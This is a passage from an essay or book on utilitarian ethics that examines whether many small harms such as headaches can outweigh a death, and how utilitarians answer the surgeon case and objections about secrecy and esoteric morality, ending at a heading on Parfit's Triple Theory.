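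Philosophers often discuss the same problem as a choice between saving one life and preventing many headaches. As Schönherr (2017) notes in *Still Lives for Headaches*, John Broome and Alastair Norcross accept that enough headaches can outweigh a life. Scanlon avoids this conclusion by requiring us to justify our conduct to each person separately. Each viewer can complain only about missing part of a football match and cannot add other people's complaints to his own, so no viewer has a complaint as strong as Jones's.

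De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend adding with Parfit's example of the collapsed building. The example doesn't help here, because it sets a life against a broken toe, and a critic of adding would also save the life. Their short introduction has a closer example, a change to public transport schedules that would make 90 percent of people slightly happier and 10 percent much less happy. They say a complete answer would require estimating whether the minority's loss is more than nine times as great as the majority's gain. On this approach, a large enough audience would justify leaving Jones in pain.

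In discussing cases such as a surgeon who kills one patient to save four, they also say that our intuitions evolved for circumstances we are likely to meet. A utilitarian could say the same about cases involving astronomical numbers of headaches. This reply works less well for the transmitter room, since World Cup matches do have enormous audiences and people do get trapped under equipment.

### Numbers too large to imagine

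Utilitarians have a more specific reason to distrust these intuitions. Our feelings about a problem often hardly change with the number of individuals it affects, which psychologists call scope insensitivity. In the early 1990s William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to cover waste-oil ponds in which migrating birds were drowning. They told one group that this would save 2,000 birds a year, a second group 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. (The questionnaire also described these birds as much less than 1 percent, less than 1 percent and about 2 percent of the population, which may have made the numbers seem more alike.)

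If multiplying the number of birds by a hundred raises our concern by only a tenth, we probably don't feel much difference between a million headaches and a trillion. Our confidence that no number of headaches could matter as much as a life would then be poor evidence that this is true. The intuition's popularity doesn't make it better evidence. Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, cites a survey by the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve in which a substantial majority shared intuitions of this kind, but they may all have the same difficulty with large numbers.

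A critic can answer that she never tried to imagine the crowd. She compared Jones with one viewer, then with another, and saw that the result would always be the same. We can also correct for scope insensitivity. A million deaths may not feel much worse than a thousand, but everyone agrees on reflection that they are. Many people reflect just as carefully on the headaches and still refuse to let someone die to prevent them. Scope insensitivity doesn't explain why reflection corrects our reaction to the deaths but not to the headaches.

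### Jones as the worst off

Parfit offers a way to justify helping Jones while still adding up benefits across people. In *Justifiability to each person* (2003), he argues against Scanlon's restriction to individual complaints, partly because it ignores how well off people already are. On the priority view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. During the match Jones is much worse off than the viewers, so relieving his pain has extra weight.

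To compare this explanation with Scanlon's, we need a case where the small benefits go to people who are badly off. Chappell gives one in his book on Parfit. We can give either five more years of life to each of a million children with cancer or fifty more years to one adult. The adult has ten times as much to gain as any child, so if we compare people one at a time, we should help the adult, though almost nobody would.

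Parfit's explanation does better here only than a view that refuses to add benefits at all. Five years of life is a large benefit, so a more moderate critic could add up the children's claims while ignoring headaches. The priority view also doesn't imply that the size of the audience is irrelevant. If being badly off multiplies the importance of Jones's pain by a million, 3,000,000,001 viewers still outweigh him. Van Gils, in *The Aggregation Problem for Scanlonian Contractualism*, nonetheless thinks Scanlon's followers could, and perhaps should, adopt a restricted form of the priority view.

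### A year or a minute

Parfit also attacked the principle that we should give one person another year of life rather than give any number of other people another minute each. He imagined a community of just over a million people who face this choice once for every member.

A year has 525,600 minutes. Suppose the community has 1,051,201 people. If we choose the year every time, each person gains one year. If we choose the minutes every time, each person gains one minute from each of the 1,051,200 choices about somebody else, or exactly two years. Following the principle therefore leaves everyone with one year less of life.

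The principle is clearly a bad one for the whole series, but it might still be right for a single choice. Parfit thought not. If a principle holds only when the choice won't be repeated, he said, it is at best a policy or rule of thumb, and a fundamental moral principle shouldn't depend on context in this way. Chappell adds an argument about value. A minute for everyone is worth as much in one round as in any other. So if choosing minutes is better over the whole series, it is better in the average round, and therefore in a single one. (This assumes that the extra minutes come during ordinary life. A minute added to someone's last hours might be worth very little.)

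Chappell's argument shows that the minutes produce more good in a single round, since other people gain two years between them and one person loses one, but a critic of adding up benefits across people already knew this. Over the series, who bears the loss changes. One person gives up a year and gets nothing in the first round, but by the end everyone has given up a year and received two.

After 1,000 rounds, each of the 1,000 people who have had their turn has given up a year in return for 999 minutes, less than 17 hours. They don't come out ahead until round 525,602. In total, though, the minutes gained exceed the time lost from the first round. So the result applies to a single choice only if the total should decide that choice, which the critic denies.

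The argument still creates a difficulty for the critic. Suppose a different doctor makes each choice, unaware of the others. If they all follow the principle, everyone ends up a year worse off. The critic must say either that every doctor acted rightly or that what each doctor should have done depended on what a million strangers were doing.

### From a death to a headache

Another argument for the utilitarian conclusion replaces the one huge comparison with many small ones. Schönherr presents a version by Dale Dorsey, who rejects its conclusion. Dorsey's chain of harms starts with the premature death of a young person. It passes through serious migraines seven days a week, then six, then five, and eventually reaches one minute of a barely noticeable headache.

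At each step, enough cases of the slightly lesser harm seem worse than one case of the greater harm. For example, it is worse for ten people to have migraines six days a week than for one person to have them every day, and worse still for 100 people to have them five days a week. The argument then assumes that "worse than" is transitive: if X is worse than Y and Y is worse than Z, then X is worse than Z. So migraines five days a week for 100 people are worse than daily migraines for one. If we continue down the chain, some number of one-minute headaches is worse than a death.

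The argument doesn't determine what the number is. If there are 25 steps and each requires twice as many people as the last, it is about 34 million. If each step requires ten times as many, it is 10²⁵, which is far more people than have ever lived.

Broome noticed a gap in Dorsey's formulation. Even if we can always find a slightly lesser harm, the steps might keep shrinking so that we never reach headaches. Schönherr replies that we can avoid this by listing the actual harms, as Dorsey's chain does.

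Dorsey tries to break the chain. He thinks that a harm that prevents someone from carrying out a major life project is worse than any number of harms that don't. Schönherr objects with the example of Bob, whose project is to become a trombonist. The noise gives Bob terrible headaches, so he takes up the flute, his second choice. On Dorsey's view, Bob's giving up the trombone is worse than a million people having serious migraines for a month, as long as none of them has to give up a project. If we raised the threshold to count only harms that ruin all of a person's projects, one ruined life would be worse than billions of people each losing every project but one. Wherever we set the threshold, there will be nearly equal harms on either side of it.

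Some critics give up transitivity instead. The best known is Larry Temkin, who argues that limits on adding sometimes apply within a single life too (Temkin 2009). Someone might refuse a year of torture, for example, even in return for an immensely long life with one extra lollipop every week. If that is reasonable, the separateness of persons can't fully explain why we resist adding up headaches, since this case involves only one person. Sidgwick's account of self-interest would also be wrong, because it adds up the good in a person's life the way utilitarianism adds up everyone's.

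### Risks we accept for convenience

Norcross points out that we already seem to accept deaths for the sake of small benefits. A much lower speed limit would save lives and delay most drivers by only a few minutes. Yet few people think a government acts wrongly by keeping the higher limit.

The obvious difference is that drivers share both the risk and the convenience. Suppose a million people have headaches, and each drives to a shop for painkillers with a one-in-a-million chance of dying on the way. On average one of them will die, but each took a reasonable risk for his own benefit. It doesn't seem to follow that we may leave Jones to die to spare a million other people their headaches. This reply doesn't fully work for speed limits, because fast cars also kill pedestrians and children who gain little from faster driving.

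It also becomes harder to maintain when a rescuer makes the choice. Kowalczyk (2024), in *A new puzzle for limited aggregation*, describes a type of case that Norcross and others have used. A cruise ship has sunk. One passenger has washed up on a desert island and will soon die of thirst, while everyone else is on a less arid island and will get a migraine. You have enough water to help, but you can reach only one island. Fog keeps you from seeing who is where, and the passengers don't know which island they are on.

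Say there are a million passengers. If you go to the desert island, you save a life, but all million get migraines, including the person you save, who is already dehydrated. If you go to the other island, one person dies and the rest are well. From each passenger's point of view, the choice is between a certain migraine and a one-in-a-million chance of death. Anyone who would risk driving to the shop for a painkiller would want you to let the person on the desert island die.

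Someone who refuses to weigh migraines against a life can answer that a real person is dying in the desert, whether or not anyone knows his name, and that he has far more at stake than anyone else. On this view, we should justify the choice to people by what will actually happen to them, even if they would all have agreed to something else beforehand.

### Counting only relevant claims

Many critics would let one person die to save enough people from losing an arm, but not to save people from losing a finger, however many there were. Limited aggregation is the view that smaller claims can together outweigh a larger one only if each is large enough to be relevant to it.

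Voorhoeve gave an influential version in 2014. On his view, a person's claim to our help is stronger the more that help would increase her well-being and the worse off she is to begin with. We first set aside any claim that is too weak compared with the strongest competing claim. Then we add up the strength of the remaining claims on each side and help the side with the greater total.

Voorhoeve decides which claims are relevant by asking what someone could permissibly do for herself. You might be permitted to save your own arm instead of a stranger's life, but you may not cure your own headache while a stranger dies. A headache is therefore irrelevant when a stranger's life is at stake, and everyone with a headache should be able to see why we ignore it.

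Schönherr doubts this is the right kind of explanation. You may favour your arm because it is yours, but a rescuer choosing between your arm and a stranger's life has no such reason. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, raises a further problem with a case in which many people have each solemnly promised to give up both arms if necessary to save a certain man's life. None of them may now favour her own arms over his life. Voorhoeve's test then makes their arms irrelevant to everyone else as well, so a rescuer should save the man however many of them lose their arms. Zhang finds this implausible, since the promises don't make anyone's arms less valuable.

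Limited aggregation can also lead to choices that go in a circle. Kowalczyk imagines three islands whose people need your medicine:

- On island A, one person will die.
- On island B, 1,000 people will each lose an arm.
- On island C, a million people will each lose a finger.

Suppose the loss of an arm is relevant to the loss of a life, and the loss of a finger is relevant to the loss of an arm, but the loss of a finger isn't relevant to the loss of a life. At A, one person will die. At B, 1,000 people will each lose an arm, which is a greater total loss than one death. At C, a million people will each lose a finger, which is a greater total loss than 1,000 arms. If you can help at only one place, you should choose B over A and C over B, but A over C when those are the only two you can reach.

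A captain with these priorities would have reason to pay a little to switch from A to B, then from B to C, then from C back to A. After paying three times, she would be no nearer to helping anyone. Privitera argues that Voorhoeve's theory can require people to bear unnecessary costs in this way. Voorhoeve responds by describing the options more finely, so that saving fingers when arms are at stake is a different option from saving fingers when a life is. Under these descriptions, the captain's priorities are strictly not circular. Privitera thinks this defence fails, and the captain would certainly still have lost her money.

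It is also unclear what to do if you can reach any of the three. Under one natural rule, you compare every claim with the strongest one present. The death on A then makes the fingers irrelevant, so you should go to B to save the arms. But if the person on A weren't there, you should go to C instead. His presence therefore means that a million people lose their fingers, even though you don't save him.

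### Three islands in the fog

Kowalczyk's new puzzle uses the same islands but adds uncertainty. Your ship is between two of them, but you can't see which two because of fog, and the three possible positions are equally likely. In each, you can go to the closer island at once or to the farther one after a delay that is stressful for the people waiting there.

| | Near A, B farther | Near B, C farther | Near C, A farther |
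|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the closer island | A, at once | B, at once | C, at once |
| Go to the farther island | B, after a delay | C, after a delay | A, after a delay |

If you accept limited aggregation, you should go to the farther island whatever your position is. B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, and the stress of waiting is too small to change this. You don't need to wait for the fog to lift, because you already know what you would decide.

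But the person on A has a one-in-three chance of survival whichever policy you follow. Going to the closer island is better for him because you save him without a delay. The same is true of everyone on B and C. If the islanders could vote, they would all tell you to go to the closer island.

So a defender of limited aggregation has to reject a plausible principle. She can deny that you should do what you would think right in every possible situation, or that you should avoid a policy whose prospects are worse for everyone. She could also deny that a given chance of a better outcome is better than the same chance of a worse one, but Kowalczyk finds this much less plausible. Unlike the shipwreck, the new puzzle doesn't depend on people being willing to take a small risk of death for a benefit, because even the most cautious islander would prefer rescue without a delay.

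Utilitarians avoid the conflict. Say the death counts for 1,000 units, each arm for 10 and each finger for 1. Compared with the closer island, going to the farther one gains 9,000 units in the first position and 990,000 in the second, but loses 999,000 in the third. These add up to zero, so only the stress is left, and the utilitarian goes to the closer island.

Kowalczyk describes two ways to revise limited aggregation. In the *ex ante* version, you compare people's expected losses before anyone knows what will happen, which implies that you should go to the closer island. In the *ex post* version, you determine which losses are relevant in each possible situation and then average the results, which implies that you should go to the farther one.

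*Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk* (Curran, 2022) applies both approaches to longtermism, the view that we have especially strong reasons to improve the far future. Curran returns to the subject in *Longtermism and Aggregation* (2025). She argues that our efforts are so unlikely to make a difference to any particular future person that, on either approach, each has only a weak complaint if we don't make those efforts. Her argument doesn't treat future lives as less valuable.

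Suppose a project would reduce by one in a million the risk of a disaster that would kill a billion people a century from now. It would save 1,000 lives on average, so a utilitarian would choose it over saving ten people today. *Ex ante*, each future person gains only a one-in-a-million chance of being saved, which may well be too small to count against a certain death. If so, a critic who rejects adding up benefits across people would save the ten. But the same reasoning applies to people alive now. A vaccine that lowered a billion people's risk of death by one in a million would also save 1,000 lives on average, and the critic would still save the ten instead.

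### When a headache gives no reason

Zhang tries to ignore headaches without ignoring numbers altogether. He agrees with Scanlon that only individuals' own reasons can justify an act, but he thinks some considerations lose all their force in some circumstances. Suppose you want a rare stamp that costs $900 and would inherit the money if your uncle died. Zhang thinks this gives you no reason at all to hide your uncle's asthma medicine, not even a weak one that his life outweighs.

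He calls this disabling. The value of a human life similarly disables the reason we would normally have to relieve a headache. Someone who counts the headache against the life is like a person who folds up a Rembrandt to steady a wobbly table. She misunderstands what kind of value the painting has, rather than just slightly underestimating it.

Paraplegia is serious enough to count against a death, so Zhang needs to explain how numbers can matter without letting people pool their claims. If you save one person instead of two others, you treat that person's life as important enough to give up two lives for it. Either of the others can object that her own life is equally important, and that saving her would have meant giving up only one life. She makes this complaint on her own behalf, although it depends on two deaths being worse than one. Zhang extends this to smaller harms by requiring that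 what we give up for each person be roughly in proportion to what that person has at stake. If you let a very large number of people become paraplegic to save one life, you give each of them far too little consideration.

The step-by-step argument concerns which outcome is worse, so Zhang can accept that enough headaches are worse than a death and still deny that we should prevent the headaches rather than the death. But his view faces a similar problem about what we should do. Somewhere down Dorsey's chain, a harm that still counts against a life must be followed by a slightly lesser harm that doesn't. If migraines two days a week count and migraines one day a week don't, we should let someone die to prevent enough of the first but not to prevent a trillion times as many of the second. Zhang might say that the boundary is vague, which would make the change less abrupt but wouldn't explain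 why such a small difference in pain should matter so much.

### Each counts for one

Parfit thought that equality supports counting how many people we can save. He wrote that we save the larger group because we give equal weight to saving each person: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." Sidgwick had also described Bentham's formula, "everybody to count for one", as a principle of pure equality. But John Taurek, who argued in 1977 that we need not save the larger group, also appealed to equal concern for each person.

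In *Each Counts for One*, Muñoz (2024) argues that equality supports neither the view that we should save the greater number nor Taurek's view that we may save either group. He compares these views to voting rules. Suppose we can save either Al or both Bob and Cait, and each votes for his or her own rescue. Under majority rule, Bob and Cait win. Under a rule that requires unanimity, each side can block the other, so neither wins, which resembles Taurek's view.

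Both rules treat voters equally, because the result would be the same if any two voters swapped places. Muñoz calls this anonymity. Only majority rule has what he calls responsiveness, which means that one more vote always breaks a tie. If we could save either Al or Bob, majority rule would give a tie, and adding Cait to Bob's side would break it. Under the unanimity rule, Al could still block them. Scanlon and the philosopher Frances Kamm both argued that Cait doesn't count equally if her presence makes no difference. Muñoz answers that nobody has more power than she does. Rules that require a two-thirds majority also fail to break some ties, and we don't usually think they treat voters unequally.

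A utilitarian can't defend leaving Jones in pain merely by saying that each viewer counts as much as he does, because someone who compares Jones with each viewer in turn also counts them equally. Muñoz finds Taurek's view almost incredible, but he suspects that no argument from neutral premises can settle whether numbers count.

### The same verdicts without sums

Critics often object to the way utilitarians justify their verdicts, by comparing one person's loss with a sum that nobody experiences. Gustafsson shows in *Utilitarianism without Moral Aggregation* (2021) that utilitarians don't need such sums. He uses four principles:

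1. If two outcomes differ only in that two people have swapped places, they are equally good.
2. If an outcome is better for someone and worse for nobody, it is better.
3. If each person would gain or lose the same amount by a change from X to Y as by a change from U to V, then X and Y are equally good if U and V are.
4. If X is at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.

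In Gustafsson's example, one person can have 4 units of well-being or two others can have 3 each. Call them Jones, Kim and Lee.

| Outcome | Jones | Kim | Lee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| G | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| F | 2 | 0 | 2 |

F and G are equally good, because Jones and Kim have merely swapped places. A change from G to F would give Jones 2 more and Kim 2 less, and so would a change from E to A. So by the third principle, A and E are equally good too. E and G are equally good because Jones and Lee have swapped places. D is better than G, since Kim and Lee both gain and Jones loses nothing. It follows that D is better than A, and we reached this conclusion without adding Kim's well-being to Lee's.

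The same steps work for large audiences because they imply that moving a unit of well-being from one person to another never makes the outcome better or worse. We can therefore move the 6,000 units at stake for Jones in the transmitter room to 3,000 viewers, two units each. The outcome is then as good as before, and it is better if one more viewer also gains. Gustafsson proves that for any fixed, finite population of two or more people, these principles rank outcomes exactly as utilitarianism does.

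Gustafsson acknowledges that the principles are not neutral. Supporters of the priority view will reject the third, because they think moving 2 units from Jones, who has 4, to Kim, who has none, is an improvement. Kowalczyk's simple version of limited aggregation is compatible with the first three but not with transitivity, as its circular choices show. Muñoz thinks Taurek should reject the first. On that view, Al's death and Bob's death are bad in different ways. Neither is worse, but they are not exactly equal, so saving Cait along with Bob need not be better than saving Al. Zhang can accept all four principles, because they concern only which outcome is better, and he denies that this settles whom we should save.

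## When the best outcome requires breaking a moral rule

Many people who would always rescue the larger group still think it wrong to kill one person to save several others. Utilitarians can't distinguish the two acts in principle, because they judge both by total gains and losses.

### The surgeon and the sheriff

A surgeon is about to perform a delicate operation. She knows that four other patients in the hospital (five in many versions) will soon die without transplants. One needs a heart, one a liver and two a kidney, and the man on her table would be a perfect donor for all of them. She could operate successfully, but nobody would be suspicious if he died. Should she kill him?

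The philosopher H. J. McCloskey described a similar choice in 1957, when white mobs still lynched Black people in the American South. In his example, a white woman has been raped, and a mob is ready to kill several of the town's Black residents. If the sheriff frames one innocent man, the mob will lynch only him.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer's *Utilitarianism* (2017) sets out the structure that most objections of this kind share. Applied to the surgeon, it looks like this:

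1. If utilitarianism is true, it correctly identifies which acts are right and which are wrong.
2. Utilitarianism implies that if killing the patient would have the best consequences, it is right to kill him.
3. It is always wrong for a surgeon to kill a patient in this way.
4. So utilitarianism is false.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a utilitarian has to reject at least one of them.

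### What would really happen

Utilitarians usually begin their reply with the facts. No real surgeon could be sure that all the transplants would succeed or that nobody would find out. If people learned that surgeons sometimes kill patients for their organs, they would stay away from hospitals and some would die. The sheriff can't be sure of keeping his secret either, because the real rapist may confess. If the white townspeople then stop trusting him, they will be quicker to form a mob next time.

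Even a tiny risk of discovery can change the result. Suppose each of the four transplants has an 80 percent chance of success. Killing the patient then saves 3.2 lives on average and ends one, a net gain of 2.2. If discovery would lead to 1,000 deaths among people who avoid hospitals, the killing does more harm than good on average once the chance of discovery exceeds 0.22 percent, or about 1 in 450.

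Utilitarians who give this reply don't dispute the second premise, which concerns only what would be right if the killing had the best consequences. They deny that utilitarianism requires surgeons to carry out such killings in the world we live in. A critic can answer that this gives the wrong reason for sparing the patient, because the patient has his own complaint against the surgeon, which doesn't depend on how other people would react to the news.

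### Standard and procedure

Utilitarians can also appeal to Sidgwick's distinction between principle and method. The standard that determines whether an act is right need not be the procedure people should use to decide what to do. Someone who tried to calculate the best outcome every time would often get it wrong, and others would find her hard to trust.

J. J. C. Smart, an Australian utilitarian, imagined a rule that gives the best result in 99 percent of cases. Suppose a woman is tempted to break such a rule on 1,000 occasions, and breaking it would be better on ten of them. Each justified breach does 10 units of good, and each mistaken one does 50 units of harm. If she recognizes nine of the ten real exceptions but also mistakes 50 of the other 990 cases for exceptions, she gains 90 units and loses 2,500. To do better than someone who never breaks the rule, she would have to make no more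 than one mistake in those 990 cases.

A good utilitarian surgeon should therefore be someone who never considers killing her patients. De Lazari-Radek and Singer make a similar point by rewriting a conversation in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. Ivan asks his brother Alyosha whether he would torture a baby to death if this would make everyone else happy for ever. Alyosha says no in the novel, but in their version he says that the torture would be right in the world Ivan describes, though he probably couldn't do it. He shrinks from violence because he grew up in a world where violence does harm, and in that world his reluctance is good.

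The distinction explains why a utilitarian can praise a surgeon who would never kill, but it does not make the killing wrong. If killing the patient really would have the best outcome, a surgeon who spares him acts wrongly, though she does so from a disposition she has good reason to keep.

### When secrecy and certainty are part of the case

Critics can now add that the surgeon knows the transplants will work, nobody will ever find out, and she will not be tempted to do it again. The first reply no longer applies, because no risk remains. She may still follow her firm rule, but the standard implies that she ought to break it. Utilitarianism can then be defended only by denying the third premise.

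De Lazari-Radek and Singer deny this. They hold that killing the patient would be right under these conditions, and that we should expect this to sound wrong. They borrow a comparison from the psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene, who likens our intuitions to a camera's automatic settings. These work well for ordinary photographs, but unusual conditions call for manual mode. Our reactions to killing evolved and were then trained in a world where killing a patient is disastrous.

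The English Roman Catholic philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe thought nobody should even consider having a court execute an innocent person. She wrote of anyone who treats this as an open question: "I do not want to argue with him; he shows a corrupt mind." De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that she gives no argument and appeals to an intuition whose origin gives us no reason to trust it.

They also argue that no moral rule holds without exception, not even the rule against torture. The United Nations Convention Against Torture bans torture in all circumstances, and they think there are good utilitarian reasons for this, since guards who want to torture will stretch any exception. But they imagine a case in which religious fanatics have ordered a nuclear attack that will slowly kill all life on Earth, and the only way to stop it is to torture their leader until he withdraws the order. They believe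 that anyone who thinks seriously about what is at stake will accept torture in this case.

This is a strong case against Anscombe, but not against someone like Ross, who thinks a duty can be weighty without being absolute. Someone with this view can consistently torture the leader to save all life on Earth and refuse to kill one patient to save four.

The appeal to how our intuitions developed also applies to an example that supports the case for impartiality, Parfit's man who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. If we should distrust our reactions to cases far from ordinary life, we should be equally careful about this one. The reply gives utilitarians a reason not to abandon their theory because of the surgeon, but it is a much weaker reason for someone who finds the killing plainly wrong to change his mind.

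### Sidgwick on secrecy

If the surgeon's act is right only because nobody will find out, secrecy can affect whether an act is right. Sidgwick accepted this in the *Methods*. In *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), De Lazari-Radek and Singer divide his statement into four claims and give an example of each. The Polish translation, *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica* (2013), includes all four claims and their examples.

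| What can be right | Example |
|---|---|
| Doing and privately advising what one should not advocate openly | Urging the public to give a tenth of their income to the poor, but telling a friend who could manage it to give more |
| Teaching one group what it would be wrong to teach another | Training a few carefully chosen interrogators to break a terrorist's will, and ordering everyone else to treat prisoners humanely |
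| Doing in comparative secrecy what it would be wrong to do openly | A general quietly sparing a deserter |
| Doing in perfect secrecy what one should not advise even in private | The surgeon killing her patient |

The deserter has two small children and faces a mandatory life sentence. Only one or two other people know what he did, and the general can trust them. The general gives him duties behind the lines, forbids him to speak of the desertion, and has the records destroyed. If soldiers learned that fathers of young children could desert without punishment, the army would fight less well. Since they won't learn of it, the children keep their father and nobody suffers.

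This doesn't conflict with Sidgwick's axiom of justice, which forbids me to treat my own case differently merely because it is mine. The general can accept that anyone else in his position may do the same, as long as their act would also stay secret.

Sidgwick thought that if people knew utilitarians approve of secret exceptions, they would trust one another less and make too many exceptions of their own. He therefore concluded that "the doctrine that esoteric morality is expedient should itself be kept esoteric". De Lazari-Radek and Singer admit that it is paradoxical to defend the doctrine in print, and tell their readers that it is good if they feel reluctant to accept it.

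### Must moral rules be public?

Many philosophers think moral rules must be suitable for everyone to know, teach to children and use to justify their conduct to one another. Hooker's *Publicity in morality* (2010), a reply to the article on secrecy, notes that people now mostly associate this requirement with Rawls, who traced it through Kurt Baier to Kant. Kant held that a policy affecting other people's rights is unjust if announcing it would defeat its purpose. The general's and the surgeon's policies both fail this test.

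De Lazari-Radek and Singer object that Rawls builds publicity into the meaning of an ethical principle. Sidgwick asked what an individual ought to do, and defining ethics as a code for a whole society excludes that question without answering it. The general still has to decide what to do about the deserter. They reply similarly to Scanlon, who bases morality on what we can justify to others. The general can't explain his decision to his troops, but whether that makes it wrong is itself a moral question.

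De Lazari-Radek and Singer are right that a definition can't settle this, but Bernard Williams, a British philosopher and leading critic of utilitarianism, suggests a way to defend publicity without one. He called Sidgwick's view "Government House utilitarianism", comparing it to white colonial officials deciding what the people they ruled should believe. De Lazari-Radek and Singer answer that utilitarians count everyone's interests equally and so would not support an empire. They add that some people do know better than others what ought to be done, and cite the debate over climate change as an example.

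De Lazari-Radek and Singer nevertheless accept much of Williams's point. Colonial officials who never discuss their plans with the people affected will easily persuade themselves that whatever suits the empire is best for everyone, and nobody can correct them. Elites have generally found it easy to justify their own privileges. A society also works better when people share a moral code and trust each other to keep it, and parents and schools can hardly teach children a secret one. People who are given false reasons for the rules don't learn to think critically about the real ones. Utilitarians who value satisfying preferences, as Singer once did, must also count most people's wish not to be deceived. De Lazari-Radek and Singer therefore think that consequentialists should nearly always be open.

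Anyone who defends esoteric morality under his own name still faces a problem. *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited*, by the economist Bryan Caplan, suggests that Singer's milder public statements about what morality requires are a noble lie. Whether or not this is true of Singer, readers who know that a philosopher thinks such lies are sometimes right have less reason to take his public advice as his real opinion, which is a drawback on utilitarian grounds too.

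Non-utilitarians have also allowed such concealment. Plato's rulers tell citizens a myth about their origins to keep them content with their place in society. Charles McFadden's Roman Catholic textbook of medical ethics advises a nurse whose feverish patient asks about his temperature to say that it is normal today, and to add silently that it is normal for someone in his condition.

### Can a true theory recommend disbelief?

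If some people would do more good by believing in absolute rules, utilitarians may have to discourage them from believing in utilitarianism. Cholbi (2020), in *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality*, calls a theory esoteric if, were it true, it would itself give some people sufficient reason not to believe it and rely on it. Those people then morally ought to believe something different from what the evidence gives them reason to believe.

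Williams thought that a theory on which nobody should think as a utilitarian would no longer deserve to be called utilitarianism. De Lazari-Radek and Singer borrow Parfit's answer that a moral theory can be true even if people would do better not to believe it. How much good a belief does depends on people's psychology and education, which can change. They also doubt that the world would be better without utilitarians, since Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick improved it. Earlier, when people called it dangerous to consult the principle of utility, Bentham replied that if consulting it does harm, then doing so goes against utility.

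This is convincing about whether the theory could be true, but it makes judging people awkward. Suppose utilitarians teach a man never to lie, because they fear he would misjudge the exceptions, and he then refuses to lie even to save an innocent person. By the utilitarian standard he has acted wrongly, yet he did what they taught him. De Lazari-Radek and Singer consider whether to judge such people by a separate standard. They also suggest that there might be only one standard, under which everyone should do what seems best to him in his circumstances. The man's refusal would then be right if he sincerely thought it best, so utilitarians who adopted this standard would give up the claim that results alone determine what is right.

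### Hooker's public rules

Hooker avoids these complications in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000) by defending a form of rule consequentialism, the view that an act is wrong if it breaks the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. A rule that doctors never kill their patients is surely one of these, so the surgeon acts wrongly even if nobody finds out.

Smart accused rule consequentialism of "superstitious rule worship". If the only point of a rule is to do good, why follow it when breaking it would clearly do more good? Adding exceptions doesn't seem to help. "Do not steal" becomes "Do not steal unless you can save a life", then gains another exception for thefts that hardly affect the owner. Once it has every exception that would do good, it permits exactly the same thefts as act consequentialism.

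Hooker limits this process by counting the burden of getting people to accept a rule. Complicated rules are hard to teach, very demanding ones are hard to accept, and everyone has to be able to apply the rules in daily life. The best code is therefore fairly simple. On the charge of rule worship, Hooker (2021), in *Parfit's final arguments in normative ethics*, refers to his earlier suggestion that a rule consequentialist can be motivated by a concern to act in ways she can defend impartially, rather than by a desire to produce the most good. She would then have no underlying aim that following the rule sometimes frustrates.

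De Lazari-Radek and Singer conclude that Hooker isn't really a consequentialist. His case for his view depends on how well it fits our considered moral convictions, and they ask whose convictions he means. If he means the general public's, they argue, these may come from prejudice, false religious beliefs or evolution, and are a poor test of a theory. If he means those of philosophers weighing the arguments, they reply that their own convictions, after reflection, favour doing what has the best consequences. This second reply shows that Hooker's method won't convince them, but it gives him no reason to give up his own convictions.

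### One genius among a million

Margaret Little asked Hooker about a case in which a million people can understand only very simple rules and one genius could do more good by following complicated ones. Hooker answered that the genius should follow the same simple rules as everyone else, unless this would lead to disaster.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer use the exception for disasters against him. In their story, this population can defend itself against a ruthless neighbour only if its soldiers hold their positions until someone orders them to retreat. If the rule allowed them to judge when resistance was hopeless, they would run at the first sign of danger. The genius is serving with a platoon when an overwhelming force attacks. He sees that resistance is useless and escapes, while the others stay and probably die. A television crew then asks him why he didn't stay.

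Suppose a soldier breaks a moral rule to avoid a disaster. If he gives that as his reason, soldiers everywhere will start using the same excuse and the country will fall. To prevent that, he has to lie, and he can tell himself that the public wouldn't understand the real rule. He is then practising esoteric morality. So Hooker has to allow esoteric morality when it is necessary to prevent a disaster, although he had called it wrong even when it does the most good.

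They add that in practice Hooker's view differs little from theirs, because he thinks that even one person's death can be a disaster. This makes the surgeon case a problem for him, since four patients are about to die. He can answer that the rule must forbid doctors to kill to prevent deaths, because otherwise patients would be terrified of them. That is a good reason for a public rule, but it again depends on what people know.

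By 2016 Hooker had conceded that what is right for someone of vastly greater intelligence may not be right for everyone else. He said rule utilitarians had been asking what is right for people of roughly similar intelligence. Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply that real people are not all of roughly similar intelligence, and that Sidgwick thought the differences large enough to justify some people in acting esoterically some of the time. But a genius must also be free of bias in his own favour, and a clever person may just be better at finding excuses.

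### Is it wrong to choose the wrong sorbet?

In their 2014 book, de Lazari-Radek and Singer agreed that rules should guide everyday decisions and public morality. Hooker argues that they should go further, because if nobody should be blamed for following the best procedure and the best public rules, there are strong reasons to think that those rules also determine which acts are wrong.

This would not follow if "wrong" meant "what there is decisive reason to avoid", as de Lazari-Radek and Singer use the word. The general might then have decisive reason to break the best public rule, whether or not anyone should blame him. Hooker therefore offers a counterexample to the definition. If you prefer strawberry sorbet to toffee sorbet, and your choice between them affects nobody else and violates no rights, you have decisive reason to choose strawberry but surely no moral duty to do so.

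Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply that Hooker has forgotten that they are hedonistic utilitarians. If you choose toffee, you get less pleasure and nobody gets more, so there is less good than there could have been. You have therefore done something wrong, though "not very wrong, of course". They admit that many people will find this absurd. They suggest that we don't normally say such things because people hardly need encouragement to do what they most enjoy, and because we save moral criticism for important matters. People may also be happier if they can make small private choices without being judged.

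Their answer is consistent, so the sorbet example can't refute someone who already accepts hedonistic utilitarianism. But it makes "wrong" a much weaker word. When most people say the surgeon would act wrongly, they mean that the patient could justifiably complain and that others could justifiably condemn the surgeon. Nobody could justifiably complain about the toffee sorbet. If wrongness has no link to complaint and blame, calling the surgeon's act "right" means only that it has the best result, which the critic granted when he described the case.

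### Parfit's Triple Theory

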